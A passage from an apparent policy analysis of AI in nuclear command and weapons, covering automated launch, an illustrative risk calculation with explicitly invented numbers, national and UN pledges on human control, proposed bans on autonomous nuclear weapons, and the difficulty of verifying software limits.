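The scenario told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would find it harder to make an automated threat believable. It would be very unlikely to show its software to an enemy, who might find a weakness in it. If automation helps governments win crises, they also have a reason to lie about having automated their forces. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and say that NATO countries shouldn't build such systems.

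These experiments are good evidence that automated launch could tempt an aggressive government, but they provide little evidence about onboard AI, because none of the participants read about a missile that steers itself. Such a missile might seem more likely to reach its target, but a leader would still have to make the suicidal decision to launch it.

### A sum with invented numbers

A simple calculation makes it easier to see what the comparison depends on. The yearly risk of an unintended nuclear attack is roughly:

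yearly risk = occasions of use × error rate × chance that nobody stops the error

Every input in the table is invented, so the results are not estimates of real risks.

| Case | Occasions a year (invented) | Error rate (invented) | Chance that nobody stops it (invented) | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory AI | 100 serious alerts | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Armed uncrewed patrols | 50 patrols | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 |
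| AI active only after a human launch order | 0 in peacetime | Any | 1 | 0 |
| Automated launch, always on | 100 serious alerts | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1, or 1 in 10 |

Under these inputs, the advisory software wrongly presents one alert in 1,000 as a nuclear attack, and leaders launch in response to one in 1,000 of those false warnings. One patrol in 100,000 develops a fault that would lead to a nuclear attack, and nothing prevents the attack. The patrols are therefore five times riskier than the advice, even though their software is 100 times more reliable, because people stop nearly all the errors in advice.

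Automated launch has the same alerts and error rate as advisory AI, but nobody reviews the warning, so the risk is 1,000 times higher. This is a worst case. If leaders turned the system on only during a crisis that produced one serious alert, the risk for that year would be 1 in 1,000. The risk should be lower still for a system like Perimeter, because it also requires signs of a nuclear explosion, a failed communications link and officers who agree to launch.

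If a missile's AI works only after a leader has ordered the launch, the peacetime figure is zero because the AI has no chance to act. Its errors could still do great harm in a nuclear war, but people would already have started that war.

### What reverses the order

Small changes to the invented inputs can put advisory AI ahead of the patrols.

| Change to the inputs | Advisory AI | Armed patrols | Which is riskier? |
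|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Patrols, 5 times |
| People miss 1 false warning in 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | Advice, 20 times |
| A lock on the warhead stops all but 1 fault in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | Advice, 200 times |
| Only 5 patrols a year | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | Advice, 2 times |
| Patrol software fails 10 times as often | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Patrols, 50 times |

The effect of human review is the hardest input to choose. Suppose an analyst, a general and the leader each miss one false warning in ten. If they judge independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000, the figure used in the first sum. If the general and the leader rely on the analyst's AI-written report, they add no protection, and the figure rises to one in ten even though there are still three people in the chain.

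The figure could also change as people get used to the technology. Horowitz expects people to show automation bias at first, and then to trust an improved system less than they should. They might then ignore a correct warning, an error this sum doesn't include. He hopes that trust will eventually match how well the system works.

For the uncrewed patrols, the lock matters most. The original figure of 1 is very pessimistic because it assumes that no crew, lock or working communications link would stop a fault from becoming a nuclear attack. The risk is zero if nobody sends nuclear weapons on such patrols, and no state is known to do so now.

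A fair comparison would also subtract the risk that existed before the AI. If warning staff used to mistake two alerts in 1,000 for an attack and AI cut this to one, the yearly risk would fall from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Some risk would remain, but the AI would have made nuclear war less likely. Uncrewed patrols could also reduce risk if they replaced something worse, such as a policy of launching at the first warning. If they were added to a secure submarine force, nearly all their risk would be new.

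### What the sum leaves out

The calculation gives every unintended nuclear attack the same weight. But a leader who believed a false warning might launch hundreds of weapons, while a faulty drone might carry only one. If a false warning led to the launch of 200 weapons, the original inputs would give an expected 0.02 weapons a year for advice and 0.0005 for patrols, making advice 40 times worse by this measure. These figures count only the weapons in the first attack, and a country hit by one weapon might retaliate with hundreds.

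It also counts only errors that lead directly to an unintended attack. Accurate AI advice can still push leaders towards war, for instance if it never suggests a concession, as in Payne's simulated crises. A weapon that never malfunctions adds nothing to the sum, even if its unpredictable path makes an adversary assume the worst and strike first. Schwartz and Horowitz's automated threats also involved no error, yet they made some people more willing to back down.

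Arms racing is harder to include in this comparison because onboard AI and advisory AI can each drive development of the other. In a scenario Hruby and Miller describe, sensors that tracked Russian hypersonic missiles would collect so much data that the United States would need AI to analyse it. Russia would then look for other ways past American defences, such as a nuclear torpedo. The United States might respond by putting more sensors in the sea, and Russia would worry that they could find its missile submarines. In such a race, one side's better AI for analysing sensor data gives the other a reason to put better AI in its weapons, so the added danger can't be attributed to either kind of AI alone.

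## Existing pledges and proposed limits

States have restricted AI in nuclear forces mostly by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises rule out automated launch, and some also restrict advisory AI. None clearly restricts what a weapon's software may do after launch or while an uncrewed platform is on patrol.

### The American, British and French promises

The most detailed pledge is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end nuclear use (quoted in Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). Because it includes "informing" the decision, the pledge covers the warnings and assessments that reach the president, and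 therefore advisory AI, as well as the launch order.

The promise probably ends when the crew launch the weapon. If "executing" also covered the weapon's flight, the United States would break its promise whenever it fired an ordinary ballistic missile, which has no human contact after launch. If the promise does end at launch, it allows AI to steer a glide vehicle around interceptors, and it allows a nuclear-armed drone to patrol without a crew as long as a person sends the order to attack. The wording doesn't settle whether a missile could pick its own target, but that would be harder to justify because choosing the target seems critical to carrying out the president's decision.

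Britain, France and the United States made nearly the same promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but referred to "sovereign decisions" instead of the president's decisions. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, Britain also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Political control normally means the prime minister's authority over nuclear use, so it would be a stretch to apply this promise to a missile's flight path, despite the broader wording of "at all times". France has stressed human responsibility and a human chain of command, though in a debate about conventional weapons. Britain and France both put crews on the submarines and aircraft that carry their nuclear weapons, so neither has had to decide what rule would apply to an uncrewed submarine or aircraft.

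### American law and Pentagon policy

In 2023, members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit the use of government funds "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Congress didn't pass it, but its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. The statement also refers to how weapon systems function, so it arguably applies to software on a missile. But it has no test for when a safeguard has been compromised, so it would be hard to use against a particular design.

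The American policy that deals most directly with a weapon's behaviour after launch is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator can make that judgement when deciding to use the weapon and doesn't have to supervise it all the way to impact. Su and colleagues explain that supporters of this approach find the phrase "in the loop" misleading because it suggests continuous contact from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice.

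The United States therefore has a stricter standard for the decision to use nuclear weapons than for what an autonomous weapon does after its release. This difference matters little in practice while American nuclear missiles have preset targets and nuclear bombers have crews. It would matter if a later government wanted a nuclear missile that could search for mobile launchers, because officials could argue that the president had exercised enough judgement by authorising the search.

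### China, India and the United Nations

At a military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding document calling for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that 60 countries adopted it. China accepted a narrower promise two months later in Lima, where President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) attributes that wording to the White House and reports that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

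The Lima statement excludes automated launch but doesn't restrict AI-written warnings, self-steering missiles or uncrewed patrols. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls it a valuable first step and describes progress since 2024 as modest. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, also treats the agreement as only a starting point.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution 80/23, which instead demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This covers advisory AI inside those systems. It probably also covers the link between commanders and an armed drone on patrol, but not the software that steers the drone or a missile in flight.

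The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. These votes are poor evidence that those states want machines to control their weapons, since three of the opponents had already promised human control in wording at least as broad as the resolution's. Nuclear-armed states may have objected to the resolution's opening, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

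In October 2026, India's representative told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Russia has been less definite. The commander of its land-based missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical", which leaves room for Russia to change its position.

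| Text | Decision to use nuclear weapons | AI advice | Weapon in flight or on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| British, French and American paper, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Not its subject | Not its subject | Requires "appropriate" human judgement, which can come before launch |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
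| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered through the command system | Covered inside the command system | Probably covers a drone's command link, but not steering |
| India's statement, 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Some countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection to these promises. According to Su and colleagues, they worry that insisting on a human decision might legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. When the United States sought support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, it left out a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons after officials from such countries raised this concern.

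### Talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI again in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. China's summary affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The American summary announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these measures have no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building rather than arms control.

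After President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This would be much broader than the 2024 statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Taken literally, Bessent's wording would rule out heat-seeking missiles that both countries have used for decades. Bessent also said that AI should not independently authorise "major" military operations, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major. Neither government has explained whether a choice a missile makes after a human orders its launch would count. The planned November exchange doesn't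 seem to have produced a published agreement on nuclear weapons.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what a more useful agreement might contain. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution propose limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants the US and Chinese governments to define "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy. This definition could help with onboard AI too, but only if they agreed to apply it after launch.

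Wider talks have done no better. A UN conference on autonomous weapons ended in November with a promise to hold further discussions within two years. About 100 countries had backed regulation of weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states, which had all boycotted the meeting, to ensure human control, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

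### What the proposed bans would allow

Several experts have proposed limits on the weapons themselves. Three examples illustrate what these limits would mean: an ordinary ballistic missile with a preset target, a glide vehicle whose AI chooses the route to a preset target, and an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. The torpedo might go straight to a port that people chose, or it might wait at sea and choose a ship.

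Hruby and Miller propose banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understand the technology better and have proven it. The ban could include provisions for some kinds of semi-autonomy. It would allow ballistic missiles but prohibit letting the torpedo select a ship to attack. The glide vehicle is harder to classify because it can avoid interceptors, which is one of the abilities Hruby and Miller associate with full autonomy. Negotiators would have to decide whether that ability is enough to justify a ban. They could use a clearer standard from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which focuses on human control over selecting and attacking targets. Under that standard, the glide vehicle would be legal because people chose its target.

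Hruby and Miller discuss a proposal by nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that commanders can't recall or redirect in a crisis. The proposal covers only weapons that meet both conditions, so ballistic missiles would remain legal because they aren't fully autonomous, even though nobody can recall them. A torpedo that chose its own target ship might also be legal if it had a working recall link. If recall were the only test, the ban would cover every nuclear ballistic missile in service, and no nuclear state is likely to agree to that.

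In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, a brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), Sethi recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons for nuclear delivery. APLN's summary doesn't restrict the prohibition to full autonomy, so it could cover the glide vehicle, depending on how states define "autonomous". Sethi also wants AI only to support human decisions, and she wants an "air gap", meaning no electronic connection, between early-warning systems and launch commands.

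Su and colleagues make the widest proposal, suggesting that a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Otherwise, a state could avoid the ban by calling its armed drone conventional. Covering these platforms would close that loophole but greatly restrict conventional forces. For example, the American B-21 bomber could no longer fly without a crew, even on conventional missions, unless the United States gave up the bomber's nuclear role.

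| Proposal | Ballistic missile | AI-steered glide vehicle | Uncrewed nuclear torpedo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hruby and Miller | Permitted | Depends on the definition of full autonomy | May go to a preset port, but may not choose a ship |
| Cox and Williams | Permitted | Permitted if not fully autonomous, or if commanders can recall or redirect it | May choose a ship only if commanders can recall or redirect it |
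| Sethi | Presumably permitted | Depends on the definition of "autonomous" | May not choose a ship; a preset port depends on the definition |
| Su and colleagues | Presumably permitted | Depends on the definition, which would also apply to a conventional version | As under Sethi's proposal, including for a conventional version |

None of these bans would remove all the dangers of uncrewed patrols. A drone that followed a fixed route and waited for a human order might not count as fully autonomous, but it could still crash abroad or lose contact with its commanders. A ban on uncrewed nuclear patrols would address these dangers more directly, whether or not the drone used AI.

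### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular examination of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authorization. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. It argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

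A review wouldn't forbid any of the three test weapons. For the glide vehicle, reviewers could ask what the software does when the sensors give conflicting positions, and recommend removing the software if engineers had no good answer. For the torpedo, they could ask what happens when it loses contact. Su and colleagues say that reviews should cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

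The main advantage of a country reviewing its own systems is that its reviewers can read the code, question the designers and examine secret test results, which a rival would not be allowed to do. They can also examine advisory AI and onboard AI together, whereas few of the proposed bans cover both. But a rival would have to trust that the review was done honestly and that the government followed its recommendations. A review is therefore better at preventing accidents than at reassuring an adversary, and a government that wants a risky weapon can ignore the findings.

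Su and colleagues suggest that partners in strategic cooperation develop common ways to assess AI risks, and they point to past cooperation on coded locks for nuclear weapons. States could do this without sharing designs. It seems realistic for Britain, France and the United States. It would be harder for the United States and Russia, though even rivals benefit when the other side's weapons don't launch by accident.

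### Counting missiles is easier than checking software

Arms control inspectors have mostly checked physical objects. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

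Even when New START was working, it revealed little about software. In 2019 Russia showed American inspectors its Avangard glide vehicle, which the treaty covered because an intercontinental missile carries it. The inspectors could see the vehicle but could not tell whether its software used machine learning. The two countries also exchanged some telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry can show that a missile turned, but not necessarily whether the software calculated the turn during flight or followed a path set before launch.

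Software is also much easier to change than a missile. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put a forbidden sensor on 40 of them. If inspectors examine ten missiles at random, they have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one with the sensor, and the country can't easily refit its missiles before each visit. If the violation is only in the software, the country can load the permitted version before inspectors arrive and restore the forbidden one after they leave, so even inspecting all 400 missiles wouldn't reveal it.

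Inspectors could use cryptography to detect changes to approved software without reading its code. They would record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters it, and check it again on later visits. But they would still have to trust the computer that produced the fingerprint and know what the original program did. With machine-learned software, they might not know this even if they had the full code, because testing has limits. The owner would also be reluctant to share the code, because a rival who understood how the software recognised targets could design decoys to fool it.

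Hruby and Miller think that a ban on full autonomy is "likely more verifiable" than a rule about recall, though they don't explain why. One possible reason is that full autonomy needs hardware. A glide vehicle without a camera, radar or other seeker can't recognise a mobile target, whatever its software. By contrast, an antenna doesn't prove that a recall signal would work, and the owner would want to keep the signal's details secret so that an enemy couldn't imitate it. Their claim is plausible for target selection but weaker for route choice, because a vehicle can change course using only ordinary navigation sensors.

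### Limits that outsiders could observe

A requirement that every nuclear carrier have a crew would be easier to check than a software ban. It would apply to the aircraft, submarines and ships that carry weapons before launch, but not to missiles in flight. Under New START, the United States converted its B-1B bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russia could inspect the changes. A new agreement could similarly forbid nuclear equipment on any aircraft able to fly without a crew. This would again be a problem for the B-21. A promise to keep a crew on board for nuclear missions would require the United States to give up much less, but satellites couldn't confirm during a flight that a crew was on board.

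A ban on uncrewed nuclear patrols would be harder to check under water. Outsiders can often see the special submarines that carry Russia's Poseidon torpedo leave port, but they can't see whether one has released a torpedo to wait at sea. If Russia allowed inspections, foreign officials could count the torpedoes on board before and after a voyage. A missing torpedo would reveal a violation, perhaps weeks after it happened. A rule that the torpedoes stay ashore except during announced tests would be simpler, but Russia would then lose most of their value as a hidden second strike.

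The Seabed Treaty, in force since 1972, may already restrict such patrols. It prohibits nuclear weapons on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, and its parties include Russia, the United States, Britain, China and India. A Poseidon resting on the bottom in international waters might breach the treaty, though Russia could reply that the treaty concerns weapons fixed to the seabed and that a vehicle able to move is more like a submarine. A torpedo hovering above the bottom would probably fall outside the treaty.

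States can also limit behaviour without banning a weapon. Su and colleagues suggest building on a 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, and on a 1989 agreement to prevent dangerous military activities. New rules could, for example, keep uncrewed vehicles away from missile submarines. An adversary can observe a vehicle that comes too close more easily than it can inspect the vehicle's code. Such rules wouldn't prevent onboard errors, but they could make an error less likely to cause a confrontation.

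### Why nuclear states might refuse

Russia has a serious objection to a ban aimed at its new weapons, which it presents as an answer to American missile defences. It would see giving up Poseidon while the United States builds more interceptors as a one-sided concession. A rule requiring crews on nuclear carriers would also demand almost no change from Britain and France, which already follow it. Russia would probably want limits on missile defence in return, but President Trump's plans make such limits unlikely.

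Small nuclear powers could object that evasion and secrecy protect their ability to retaliate. A government with 50 missiles might fear that inspectors would learn where the missiles are or how they get past defences. This objection is strong against intrusive inspections, fairly strong against a ban on all AI steering, and much weaker against a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. A country can use preset coordinates to retaliate against cities and bases, and it has ways to evade defences without AI.

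US President Donald Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed a non-binding pledge on military AI that 35 countries, including Britain and France, supported. The Dutch defence minister, quoted in Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each wants responsible limits but fears that its rivals won't observe them.

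That dilemma is worst for limits nobody can verify. A state that gives up learned steering can't be sure that its rival has done the same, and it might lose part of its ability to retaliate if the rival cheats. It would give up less by keeping its bombers crewed and its torpedoes in port, and it could watch for at least some violations by its rival. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls for the major nuclear states to commit to human control of nuclear use, ideally in a binding agreement. As far as outsiders know, none of these states has a nuclear weapon that selects targets onboard, so they could add a ban on such weapons now without having to dismantle anything, though the ban would be hard to verify fully.
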